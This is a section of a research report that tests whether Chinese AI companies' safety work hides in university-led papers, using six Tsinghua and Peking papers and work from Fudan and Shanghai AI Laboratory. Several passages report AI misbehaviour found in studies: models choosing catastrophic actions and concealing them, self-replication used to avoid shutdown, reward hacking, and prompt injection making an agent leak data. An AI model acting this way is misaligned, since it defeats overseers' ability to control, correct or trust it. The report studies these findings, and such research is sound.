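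### What a joint paper does for a company's safety grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures.

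The final result is a grade, so a Tsinghua-led paper with Zhipu authors does not automatically raise Zhipu's score. It can help only if the reviewers' evidence includes it and they regard it as partly Zhipu's work. The Institute also sent the companies a survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Reviewers therefore relied more on public evidence for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that evidence is thin for Chinese models. China Economic Review reported that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases it examined.

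More credit for joint papers would probably raise the Chinese companies' safety scores only modestly. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Zhipu 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 0.98, on a scale where a C is worth about 2. The three leaders were Anthropic with 2.67, OpenAI with 2.31 and Google DeepMind with 2.08. Technical research on controlling advanced models mainly affects one of the index's six categories, existential safety. If the categories have about equal weight, raising Zhipu by two grades in that category would add 0.33 to its overall score, bringing it to 1.45. That would put Zhipu ahead of xAI, which scored 1.17, but still well behind the three leaders.

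The other categories include risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Papers co-written with Tsinghua cannot replace a published policy on when to stop deploying a dangerous model, so a company could do much uncredited research and still deserve a low grade.

The latest results do not divide neatly by country either. The three companies that failed in summer 2026 were DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from Europe, according to the Future of Life Institute. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Zhipu, ranked above xAI.

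### Whether Western companies would gain as well

Western companies also write joint papers, so a counting rule that leaves out Chinese companies' joint papers will leave out Western ones too. Strauss and colleagues studied mostly American companies and divided the credit for each paper among its authors. About 29% of the credit for the companies' generative AI papers went to people outside the companies. Any correction that gives Chinese companies full credit for joint papers must also give it to Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

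Fellowship programmes are a common source of Western joint papers. MATS, for example, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at AI companies, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship. A fellow may be the first author and list the programme or a university as their affiliation, while the company mentor appears last. Such a paper would not be credited to the company under first-author counting, but it would be under a test like Concordia's, which uses the last few names.

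In Chinese papers that a professor directs, by contrast, the university holds the senior position. If these patterns are typical, first-author counting understates companies' work in both countries, but group-based counting puts Chinese companies at a greater disadvantage. Using Concordia's list for China and a list of company publications for the West would distort the comparison further, because it would apply a stricter test to China.

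Whether a correction "closes the gap" also depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose Chinese companies lead five safety papers and have authors on another 25 that universities lead, while Western companies lead 60 and have authors on another 40. Including the papers that companies co-authored but did not lead reduces the ratio of Western to Chinese papers from 12 to about 3.3, but increases the difference from 55 papers to 70.

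| Invented example | Chinese companies | Western companies | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led papers only | 5 | 60 | 55 | 12 to 1 |
| All company-linked papers | 30 | 100 | 70 | 3.3 to 1 |

The correction makes the Chinese companies look much better in relative terms, because their total grows sixfold while the Western total grows by two thirds. But the difference between the totals widens from 55 papers to 70, because the correction adds more papers to the Western total. The ratio between them still falls because the Chinese companies start from so few papers that even a much smaller addition is a larger proportional increase.

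The ratio is the main figure for judging whether Chinese companies are as inactive as they seem, but the amount of safety work on each side is better compared using the difference.

Data on the size of the correction are poor. In the 24 items from Concordia's 2024 report, moving from fractional to whole counting raises Chinese companies' credit from four to five, or 25%. For the companies that Strauss and colleagues studied, the same change raises the total by about 41%. This gives little support to the idea that Chinese companies gain unusually much from whole counting, but the comparison is between five safety papers and more than two thousand papers on generative AI in general, and the two calculations split credit differently. The only safe conclusion is that the Western correction is too large to ignore.

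Any correction to the counts for Chinese papers would also credit some of the work to a Western company. Microsoft Research Asia appears on two of the seven company-linked items in the recount, so a count of "industry co-authors on Chinese safety papers" that includes it will overstate what Chinese companies contribute. A count by company credits papers by ByteDance's American researchers to China, while a count by location credits them to the United States.

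## Safety papers led by Tsinghua and Peking University

Six papers from 2023 to 2025 give a first indication of what company staff contribute to university safety research. Four are about the safety or alignment of language models: one by Zhipu and Tsinghua, and three from Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua. DeepSeek wrote the other two with academics at Tsinghua and Peking University. Those two help test whether joint papers mainly serve capability research, which makes models more powerful or cheaper to run.

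The six papers are fairly well known and were selected by title, so they are neither a complete list nor a random sample. They include no safety paper led by Peking University, and the four safety and alignment papers all date from before 2025. Concordia AI's descriptions of two newer Tsinghua papers partly make up for the lack of recent work.

### Zhipu and the Tsinghua group behind it

Company and university are hardest to separate in Zhipu's case. Researchers from the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua's computer science department founded the company in 2019, including Tang Jie, who remained a professor at the university. The group's research became the basis of Zhipu's products. Du Zhengxiao was the first author of the 2021 paper that introduced GLM, the model family Zhipu still develops, and Zeng Aohan was the first author of the 2022 paper on a much larger version. Du and Zeng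 later listed both Zhipu and Tsinghua as affiliations. Yang Zhilin, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later founded Moonshot.

When Zhipu and Tsinghua publish a joint paper, often some of the authors belong to both institutions and the model they study began as university research. Such a paper is therefore not a case of a company approaching an outside university.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of human feedback to train ChatGLM, Zhipu's chatbot at the time. Seven of the 11 authors list Zhipu as an affiliation, and five of those also list Tsinghua. The first author, Hou Zhenyu, lists Zhipu first and Tsinghua second. Niu Yilin, who contributed equally, lists only Zhipu. The last four authors, who include Huang Minlie and Tang Jie, list only Tsinghua. Whether this counts as a Zhipu paper or a Tsinghua paper therefore depends on whether one goes by the first authors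 or the last. The paper has no internship note, and its main text names no funder.

The method has three stages. First, annotators saw a question with two answers and chose the better one, considering both helpfulness and safety. This produced 221,866 comparisons. Second, the team trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score that stands in for human judgement. The training minimised

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

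where x is the question, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the other answer and r the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, so the loss falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Third, the team trained the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Much of the paper is about problems the team ran into. Annotators tended to prefer longer answers, so the team balanced the data to keep the reward model from rewarding length. Scores also varied widely between tasks, so the team rewarded the chatbot for beating a reference answer to the same question instead of for its raw score. After training, the chatbot sometimes called itself "an AI assistant" instead of using its name, and it produced invalid JSON, a data format that other software has to read. Adding some ordinary training on human-written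 answers reduced these problems.

On 400 Chinese test instructions, human judges preferred the new version of the 32-billion-parameter model 30% of the time and the old version 15% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The model's score on AlignBench, an automatic test of Chinese-language ability, rose from 6.37 to 6.75 out of 10. Some of that gain may come from longer answers, which GPT-4, the grader, tends to favour. The reward model matched human preferences only about 65% of the time.

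These details are a better guide to ownership than the author line. The team worked on the company's product and drew its questions from real uses of such a chatbot. An academic group with no product would have had little reason to study whether the chatbot remembered its name. Hou and colleagues also estimate that one method for a model of this size needs 8 or 16 servers, each with eight high-end chips, running for two to three days. The paper also reports that the resulting models ran Zhipu's website and mobile apps. Judged by topic, payment and use, this looks like the company's own work.

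This paper is a much less convincing example of hidden safety research. Zhipu is the first institution listed, so the company's role is easy to see. The paper also has little safety content and describes ordinary alignment training rather than frontier safety work. Annotators considered safety when they compared answers, but neither the human nor the automatic evaluation had a safety category. Both measured skills such as writing, mathematics and role-play.

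### Huang Minlie's group

Huang's group is a better test of the claim because it is one of the most active university groups in the field and its papers are more clearly about safety. Three of its papers show how the group works. All three have the doctoral researcher Zhang Zhexin as first author and Huang as last and corresponding author.

The earliest of these papers, *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), collects 11,435 multiple-choice test questions in Chinese and English on seven topics, including physical health, illegal activities, privacy and bias. Some came from existing datasets and some from Chinese school exams on subjects such as "morality and law". For topics with too few questions, the team had ChatGPT write more and checked them by hand. One question is about safe ways to keep food from drying out in a microwave.

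Six of the ten authors are at Tsinghua, two are at Northwest Minzu University and one is at Peking University. The tenth, Long Chong, is at the research institute of China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator that is not among the ten main AI companies in this report. Two state science grants paid for the work, and the paper has no internship note.

GPT-4 scored highest of the 25 models, with 89% in both languages. GPT-3.5 came next with about 80%, and guessing would score about 37%. Chinese companies' online models refused questions with sensitive keywords, so the team tested them on a filtered set of 2,100 Chinese questions. Zhipu's ChatGLM2 came second on that set with 86.8%, about three points behind GPT-4.

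SafetyBench shows how company ties can be missing from the author line. Two of its authors, Tang Jie and Liu Xiao, list only Tsinghua. Tang had co-founded Zhipu. Liu listed both Zhipu and Tsinghua on the ChatGLM-RLHF paper seven months later, but may have joined Zhipu in between. An affiliation count therefore gives Zhipu no credit for SafetyBench, even with whole counting, although at least one author had a close connection to the company. There is no sign that this connection affected the results.

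Even so, the topic seems to have come from the university. The team adapted the seven subjects from eight that Huang's group had used in an earlier study of Chinese models. A company preparing for the Chinese regulator's review would have wanted to keep the eighth, "sensitive topics", but the team dropped it because the right answer to a political question might differ between Chinese and English contexts.

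The group's next project, *ShieldLM*, again covered sensitive topics. It is a model that checks whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) saw disagreement over what counts as safe as the main problem. If a user voices a prejudice and the chatbot changes the subject without correcting it, a lenient reader would accept the answer but a strict one would not. The team labelled 14,387 pairs of questions and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. For each controversial pair, annotators wrote one rule that would make the answer safe and another that would make it unsafe. GPT-4 then wrote explanations to match the human labels. The finished model judges answers by a developer's own rules and explains its verdicts.

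ShieldLM was right 89.3% of the time on the group's own test set, compared with 79.2% for GPT-4. It also beat GPT-4 by two to seven percentage points on three outside datasets. The biggest difference was on controversial cases with a strict rule, where ShieldLM followed the rule 93.4% of the time and GPT-4 half the time.

The paper has no company authors, although a company would need a filter with adjustable rules like this one to meet changing content standards. Five of the 11 authors are at Tsinghua, four at Peking University and one at Beihang University, while Sun Hao gives no affiliation. The same two state grants paid for the work, and the paper has no note about an internship.

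The only visible link to a company is that the team built ShieldLM on Qwen-14B-Chat, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The choice of model made little difference, since average accuracy fell only from 81.6% to between 79.1% and 80.6% when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with five other models. The paper also doesn't belong firmly to frontier safety, because the team describes power seeking and manipulation as out of scope and leaves them for future work.

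The third paper is closer to frontier safety because it tests agents, which can act as well as write. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses 349 simulated environments, such as an email account, a smart home and a public forum, and 2,000 new or adapted test cases. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate and a tool returns a false figure of 50%. The agent fails if it passes on the figure without checking it with another available tool. Other failures include turning off every fire alarm when asked and emailing the wrong person called John.

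None of the 16 agents behaved safely in more than 60% of the cases. Claude 3 Opus did best, at 59.8%. Among the Chinese models, the largest Qwen model scored 37.3%, Zhipu's GLM4-9B 36.5% and DeepSeek-V2.5 34.2%. On average, the agents were safe in 68% of the cases that involved only text and 30% of those that involved actions. Warning the agents about common mistakes helped the stronger ones a little. All of these models are about two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

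All seven authors are at Tsinghua, and no funder or internship appears in the main text. The team again used an Alibaba model, training Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether an agent had behaved safely. On a sample of 200 records, the trained model was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues trained it using a method from ShieldLM, in which GPT-4 explains human labels. This is the clearest later use of ShieldLM in these papers, and it was by the same university group.

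Of the 28 author listings across the three papers, one has a company affiliation, with China Mobile. This is evidence against the hidden-channel claim, at least for Huang's group up to the end of 2024. The group chose related topics over several years, had public funding for at least two of the papers, and could get the companies' models without asking them. Its professors may have business interests, but the author affiliations do not show AI companies doing their safety research through this group.

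### Newer Tsinghua papers on agents and catastrophic risk

Companies may have become more involved since then. In 2026, researchers at Tsinghua and Ant Group published a security framework for OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. The five-layer framework covers the agent's whole life cycle, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #26*. We would expect this kind of co-authorship if the claim is true, and Ant Group is one of the ten companies.

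The circumstances suggest a practical motive, though. A government vulnerability database had warned about OpenClaw in early February. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance a week later. A payments company has reason to stop attackers from taking over agents that might handle money. The co-authorship is also clear enough that Concordia named both institutions together.

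"Nuclear Deployed", a Tsinghua paper from March 2025, is much more clearly about severe risks. It studies how agents make decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The researchers ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading models. Many models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious prompting and then tried to conceal what they had done. Models that were better at reasoning often posed a higher risk.

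Xu Wei of Tsinghua was one of the senior authors, and others came from Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory. Concordia's summary names no company, but it does not list every author. The paper fits the general pattern in this small group, where company co-authors are harder to find the more directly the research concerns deception or catastrophe.

Company staff do sometimes co-author frontier safety research with academics, though not always with academics at the two universities. Of the seven technical papers that Concordia AI highlighted in the same issue, two involved a Chinese company. Alibaba's DAMO Academy wrote one without outside partners. Staff at Xiaohongshu, a social media company, wrote the other with researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They propose that people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves by judging criticisms of its answers,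 or criticisms of those criticisms, because these may be easier to assess than the answers. Two in seven is similar to the share in the sample from Concordia's 2024 report, but both samples are too small to show a trend.

### The limited evidence on Peking University

There is less evidence for Peking University. The best example of a joint safety paper is still the study of backdoors in AI agents written with Tencent's WeChat AI team. One paper on resistance to attack is not enough to establish how often such co-authorship happens or whether Tencent chose the topic.

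Other researchers in China use work from Yang Yaodong's alignment group. The ShieldLM team took its English test questions from BeaverTails, a dataset by Ji Jiaming, Yang and others that contains attempts to provoke harmful answers. The team also tested existing safety checkers on about 1,800 labelled answers from the dataset, and even GPT-4's judgments matched the labels only 65% of the time. Hou and colleagues cited the group's Safe RLHF method in their paper on ChatGLM.

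The citation shows that people at Zhipu knew of the Peking University method, but not that they used it. Neither connection involves co-authorship. The author lines of Yang's papers, particularly the newer ones on deception, would be a far better test. If several had authors from companies such as Alibaba, the case for a hidden channel would be considerably stronger than it looks from the Tsinghua papers.

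### DeepSeek's papers with both universities

DeepSeek's joint papers are useful for comparison because company staff outnumber academics on them. The first is about reward models, which Zhipu also needed. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. This works well for questions with checkable answers, as in mathematics, but less well for general questions, where the standard for a good answer varies.

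In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own principles for judging answers to each question, criticise the answers against them and score each from 1 to 10. During training, the model received a reward of 1 when it ranked the best answer first and −1 otherwise. Because its principles differ from one run to the next, the team could run it many times and add up the scores. A second model picked out the better half of the judgements.

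With one run per question, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 69.9% across four benchmarks. With 32 runs, the average rose to 71.0%, or 72.8% with the second model's help. GPT-4o scored 71.3%. On one benchmark, 32 runs also brought the model roughly level with a version 25 times its size, so extra computation during judging could replace a much larger model.

Six of the paper's eight authors list DeepSeek as an affiliation, and the other two list only Tsinghua. The first author, Liu Zijun, was a Tsinghua student who, according to a footnote, did the work during an internship at DeepSeek. The last author is at DeepSeek. The main text names no funder. The team started from Gemma 2, a Google model, and also trained several of DeepSeek's own models.

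Whether this is safety research is debatable. A reward model shapes what a chatbot learns to do, and a chatbot trained with a poor one may learn to exploit its mistakes. In their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to "scale human oversight more efficiently and effectively", and Concordia's definition of alignment research might well include it. But every result in the main text concerns how accurately the model judges answers. For future work, the team suggests using such models in reinforcement learning, using more computing power for both the reward model and the model it scores, and evaluating other models. The first two would mainly help DeepSeek build better chatbots, so the safety benefits seem real but secondary.

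The paper with Peking University is purely about capability. Language models normally use a process called attention to compare each new word with every earlier word in a text, which takes a lot of computation for long documents. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by having the model read compressed summaries of the earlier text, examine only the most relevant blocks in full and always keep the most recent 512 tokens (words or parts of words). For a text of about 65,000 tokens, the model had to load the equivalent of only 5,632, which should make writing about 11.6 times faster. In training at that length, the attention calculation ran up to nine times faster when the model made predictions and up to six times faster when it learned from its errors. The model averaged 0.456 on nine general tests, slightly higher than the 0.443 with ordinary attention.

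Twelve of the 15 authors list DeepSeek as an affiliation, including its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The first author, Yuan Jingyang, lists both DeepSeek and Peking University. Two others list only Peking University, and one is at the University of Washington. Peking University's entry also names a "PKU-Anker LLM Lab", apparently after the electronics company Anker. A count that recorded only the university's name would miss this apparent link. The team trained a new 27-billion-parameter model using a DeepSeek design, which suggests that DeepSeek provided much of the computing.

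DeepSeek's later use of the idea is also easier to trace than any later use of the safety papers by Huang's group. The company cited it in the report on its next major model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Its V4-Flash model combines compressed history, selection of relevant positions and a window of recent tokens, according to *LeanSparse* (2026), a paper on running such models with less memory. The main components are the same as in the 2025 design, though the details differ.

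DeepSeek therefore co-authors research with both universities when the result helps it build models. Two papers cannot show that joint authorship mainly serves capability research, particularly since both became well known because they were useful. But they do show that when DeepSeek is clearly in charge of a project, most of the authors, including the last, are its staff, and even the doctoral student lists the company first. If DeepSeek ran joint safety research the same way, it would be easy to find in most counts.

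### How counting rules treat the six papers

The author lines list the affiliations needed to apply the counting rules. In the table, an author affiliated with both a company and a university counts as half for each.

| Paper | Authors listing a company | Company's fractional credit | First author's first institution | Last author's institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, ChatGLM-RLHF | 7 of 11 | 0.41 | Zhipu | Tsinghua |
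| Zhang and colleagues, SafetyBench | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | Tsinghua | Tsinghua |
| Zhang and colleagues, ShieldLM | 0 of 11 | 0 | Tsinghua | Tsinghua |
| Zhang and colleagues, Agent-SafetyBench | 0 of 7 | 0 | Tsinghua | Tsinghua |
| Liu and colleagues, reward modelling | 6 of 8 | 0.69 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Yuan and colleagues, sparse attention | 12 of 15 | 0.77 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |

Whole counting links two of the four safety and alignment papers to companies, while first-author counting links one. SafetyBench accounts for the difference because it has one author from China Mobile. Both rules link one of the four papers to the ten main AI companies, so first-author counting misses none of their links in this small sample.

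Counting by group gives a different result. The ChatGLM paper lists only Tsinghua for its last three authors, so Concordia's test for key groups would credit it to the university and leave companies with none of the four. This clearly undercounts company research, since the work was for Zhipu's own product. The result depends almost entirely on how Tang Jie, the second-to-last author, is classified. Zhipu gets no credit if he counts as a Tsinghua professor, but if he counts as a founder of Zhipu, the paper goes towards the three papers that a company team needs.

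## Safety papers led by Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory

If the hidden-channel claim is right, company engineers should appear in the middle of long, university-led author lists. Huang Minlie's papers at Tsinghua list almost no company engineers, but *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), from Fudan, fits the pattern well. Three of its 27 authors, in fourth, 16th and 21st place, list ByteDance as an affiliation. Fudan's language-processing group supplied the first three authors, who contributed equally, as well as the last four and all four corresponding authors. ByteDance gets one credit for the paper under whole counting, 0.11 under fractional counting, and none under first-author or group-based counting.

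### Fudan's work on human feedback

The paper covers the last stage of training from human feedback, in which the chatbot learns from the reward model's scores. The usual algorithm at the time was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a third model, the critic, predicts the score. If the score is higher than predicted, training makes the chatbot more likely to write similar answers. A frozen copy of the original chatbot serves as a reference, so developers have to run four models together. Training often failed, and few of them had explained how to prevent this.

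Zheng and colleagues attributed many failures to what they call pattern collapse, in which the chatbot picked up habits that the reward model scored too highly and its answers grew longer. Its scores kept rising, but evaluations by humans and GPT-4 showed no matching improvement, so the scores were useless as a warning sign. The team found it more informative to track answer length, the chatbot's certainty about its own wording and its distance from the original model.

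They then compared the known remedies and combined the best ones in a version called PPO-max. Its central step adjusts each score before the chatbot learns from it:

adjusted score = clip((r − m) / s, −δ, δ) − η × KL

Here r is the reward model's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of earlier scores. The clip function limits values to between −δ and δ, so one extreme score cannot dominate the training. KL measures how far the chatbot's word choices have moved from the original's, and η sets the size of the penalty for this change. The team also trained the critic in advance. PPO lowered the chatbot's performance on a Chinese exam-style test, but mixing some ordinary text back into the training reduced the decline.

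On English questions meant to provoke harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max version 62% of the time and the earlier version 5%. The margin was smaller on ordinary requests, 44% to 30%. The team also compared its models with ChatGPT on the harmful questions, using GPT-4 as the judge. After training, the English model lost 24% of these comparisons, down from 45%, and the Chinese model lost 29%, down from 37%.

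This work is mostly ordinary alignment training. The harmful questions covered privacy, toxic and biased prompts, and political sensitivity, which any chatbot has to handle before it can launch in China. Pattern collapse is closer to frontier safety, because it is a simple case of reward hacking, and a more capable model could exploit its graders in more damaging ways. But Zheng and colleagues studied it because it ruined training runs, and their main experiments used a seven-billion-parameter model.

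PPO-max had some lasting influence. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a more stable variant of PPO. By then developers had alternatives to PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents PPO as the dominant method of early large systems and lists its heavy computing requirements among its drawbacks. Neither survey connects PPO-max with a ByteDance product.

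Little evidence suggests that ByteDance directed the project. The team started from Meta's LLaMA and a Chinese adaptation of it, not a ByteDance model. It used public English preference data and wrote a small amount of Chinese data itself. It published the code and the reward models, so ByteDance's competitors could use them too. In the limitations section, Zheng and colleagues credit their own laboratory's core members with pursuing an uncertain direction and mention a shortage of time and resources. ByteDance may still have helped with computing. The experiments ran on machines with eight high-end Nvidia chips each, and Zheng and colleagues describe the hardware without naming its owner.

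The sequel, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), is better evidence of who set the agenda. It again had 27 authors, 16 of whom had worked on the first paper. The three ByteDance authors were gone, and two people from Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, were listed 20th and 21st. The research continued at Fudan with a different company, which suggests that the university group directed it and the companies joined for a while. If ByteDance had commissioned the series, we would expect its staff to have stayed.

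The second paper is about errors in human preference data. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair of answers, they calculated how much higher each model scored the answer that people had chosen, then averaged the ten differences. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that even after training on the human label, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher.

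GPT-4's judgements mostly supported the method. They matched the human labels for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, but for 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Training on the lowest fifth of the data made a reward model worse than guessing, and reversing those labels made the data useful. The team also developed ways to keep a reward model accurate as the chatbot changes, which allowed three to four rounds of steady improvement. Any company that trains chatbots could use this work, but it has no particular connection with cameras or severe risks.

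### Fudan's tests of self-replication

Another Fudan team tested AI systems for a severe risk, self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) found that two systems could replicate themselves, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The team also reported that the systems could use this ability to avoid shutdown and create a chain of copies.

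*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) extended the team's tests and reported that 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. Systems built on more capable models generally did better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on related tasks and judged the risk to be minimal. The Fudan team said it followed the same evaluation protocol and reached a more worrying result. The tests measure whether a system can copy itself in a prepared setting, but they don't show that it would escape from a company's servers.

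Both papers list Fudan's School of Computer Science as the only affiliation and give a contact address at Fudan. Alibaba's name appears because the team tested an Alibaba model. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 both have open weights, so the team did not need private access from Alibaba or Meta. Testing a closed model as a paying customer would not require a company's cooperation either. Crediting Alibaba with this research because its model was tested would also mean crediting Meta for a paper warning that Meta's model had crossed a red line.

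Company staff co-authored Fudan's research on human feedback, which every chatbot developer needs, but the university's self-replication papers list no company. This difference matters for the claim, but four papers are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as the two with company authors date from before 2025.

### What kind of institution Shanghai AI Laboratory is

Shanghai AI Laboratory is harder to classify than Fudan because it neither grants degrees like a university nor depends on selling a product like a company. The Shanghai city government funds it and announced it at the 2020 World AI Conference, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the full version of IAPS's survey. The laboratory develops its own models, including the InternVL family, which can read images as well as text.

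Shanghai AI Laboratory's leaders have had close ties to companies. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, founded SenseTime, a large computer-vision company, and led the laboratory until his death in late 2023. At least two researchers also worked at both SenseTime and the laboratory, though IAPS did not try to measure the overlap. Zhou Bowen succeeded Tang in 2024. He had spent more than a decade at IBM and then led AI research at the online retailer JD.com, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a profile of three senior researchers.

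The laboratory may also have ties to Tsinghua. A publication list on the website of Tsinghua's electronic engineering department includes a report the laboratory published on severe AI risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), with Zhou among the listed contributors. The entry does not show that Zhou or any other contributor has a post at Tsinghua. If one did, someone who classified papers by university posts could credit Tsinghua with research directed in Shanghai. Zhou's past jobs at IBM and JD.com do not justify crediting either company.

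Zhou has made safety a larger part of the laboratory's work. He argues for an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. The profile describes the laboratory as one of the most active safety research organisations in China and the source of much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

### The laboratory's risk reports

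The first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from July 2025, tested models for seven severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. Most stayed in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models reached yellow.

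The title page of this version credits only the laboratory. The online listing (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names the individual authors, including Duan Yawen, whom Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* identifies as a research manager at Concordia. A count based on the title page would miss this outside contributor. Duan's contribution is not hidden company work, because Concordia is a social enterprise and does not build models, but a count could also miss a company engineer if a paper has only a collective byline.

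Concordia wrote the underlying risk framework with the laboratory, and it also produces the counts of Chinese safety papers in which the laboratory does well. Concordia is therefore not fully independent of the laboratory, although the counts follow published rules and the partnership need not have affected them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 under the same title in February. All 21 authors are listed under the laboratory's name. The first three led the project jointly, the last two are the corresponding authors, and Zhou is third from the end. In the acknowledgements, the team describes the work as a collaboration between departments, thanks Concordia for its part in the earlier version, and mentions no company.

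The new version covers five of the seven risks in more detail. In one experiment on deception, Liu and colleagues at the laboratory found that a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too when flawed examples made up only 1% to 5% of its training data. In another experiment, the team trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the average shift in their opinions by 62% for a small Qwen model and 49% for a larger one.

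To test self-replication, the researchers put each AI agent in charge of an online service while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of the service. The agent passed the final stage if it set up a separate copy that the process would not affect. Fourteen of the 21 model versions never passed this stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed in 70% of its runs and DeepSeek-V3 in half. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

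The cyberattack tests are based on PACEbench, a set of simulated networks that the laboratory built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that none of the seven models in the original study could get past real cyber defences. Version 1.5 expanded PACEbench to 32 environments. The models still had limited success, and Liu and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous high-level attacks to be low at that point.

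The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu built eight of the 13 models on the report's main list. They are six of the ten companies most relevant to the hidden-channel claim. Their models' inclusion does not make the report an industry project, because the team chose models that were available by the end of January 2026, and even the two closed Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and a version of Doubao, were commercial products. In a separate test of how agents change after using a social network, the team left out the leading closed models because of "practical constraints". It would probably have had fewer such constraints if the developers had been partners.

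One link to a company appears only in the technical details. The commands that Liu and colleagues reproduce from the self-replication test refer to software stored on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service. The laboratory may simply have been a paying customer, like thousands of other organisations, and selling it computing would not on its own suggest that ByteDance had any interest in its research.

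### A safety-trained version of an Alibaba model

In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory modified a company's model instead of only testing it. It trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles text and images, to reason about safety before answering.

The training had four stages. The model first learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning improved its general abilities, then its abilities and safety together. The third stage rewarded shorter reasoning, because the team had found that long reasoning gave the model more chances to go wrong. The last stage taught it to search for outside information and check its answers. Separate models, called "verifiers", graded the model on safety, values and factual knowledge. The team trained the safety verifier on 45,000 examples with text and images, along with text from other sources,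 and the values verifier on 80,000 examples.

The finished model outperformed the original Qwen model on safety tests by an average of about 47%. It scored 92.0% on a test that pairs dangerous requests with related images, and 65.3% on FLAMES, the laboratory's own test of values. Its average on five tests of general ability rose from 61.2% to 68.9%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The laboratory does not consider this significant, but 11 points is a large drop in a skill that users notice every day.

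*SafeWork-R1* is closer to alignment training than to research on severe risks. It uses "safety" to include values and trustworthiness, and its human evaluation covered subjects such as self-harm, discrimination and religious belief. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is sceptical of Zhou's presentation of the project as a way to make AI safe by design, arguing that the training method does not obviously differ from the standard one for leading models.

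The title page again gives only the laboratory's name. A list at the end sorts the contributors by role, with Zhou as scientific director and Lu Chaochao as overall technical lead. It does not give their affiliations, so it would not show whether a contributor was also a student at Fudan or an engineer at SenseTime. The acknowledgements name individuals but no companies.

The choice of Qwen is weak evidence of a link to Alibaba, because the team applied the same method to one of its own InternVL models and to a DeepSeek model. The team also appears to have had plenty of computing power. It tested its training software on 512 Nvidia A800 chips and reported that the software worked almost as efficiently on more than 1,000. The laboratory probably does not need a company's help to work on that scale, though a university group might.

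### Where companies do work with the laboratory

The clearest safety cooperation between companies and the laboratory is on standards. The laboratory leads a working group on safety evaluation within the China Cyberspace Security Association, which the internet regulator manages. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the group's members in 2024 included Alibaba's cloud business, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and several universities. A SenseTime subsidiary and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among the organizations that helped the laboratory draft a guide to evaluating models that handle images and text.

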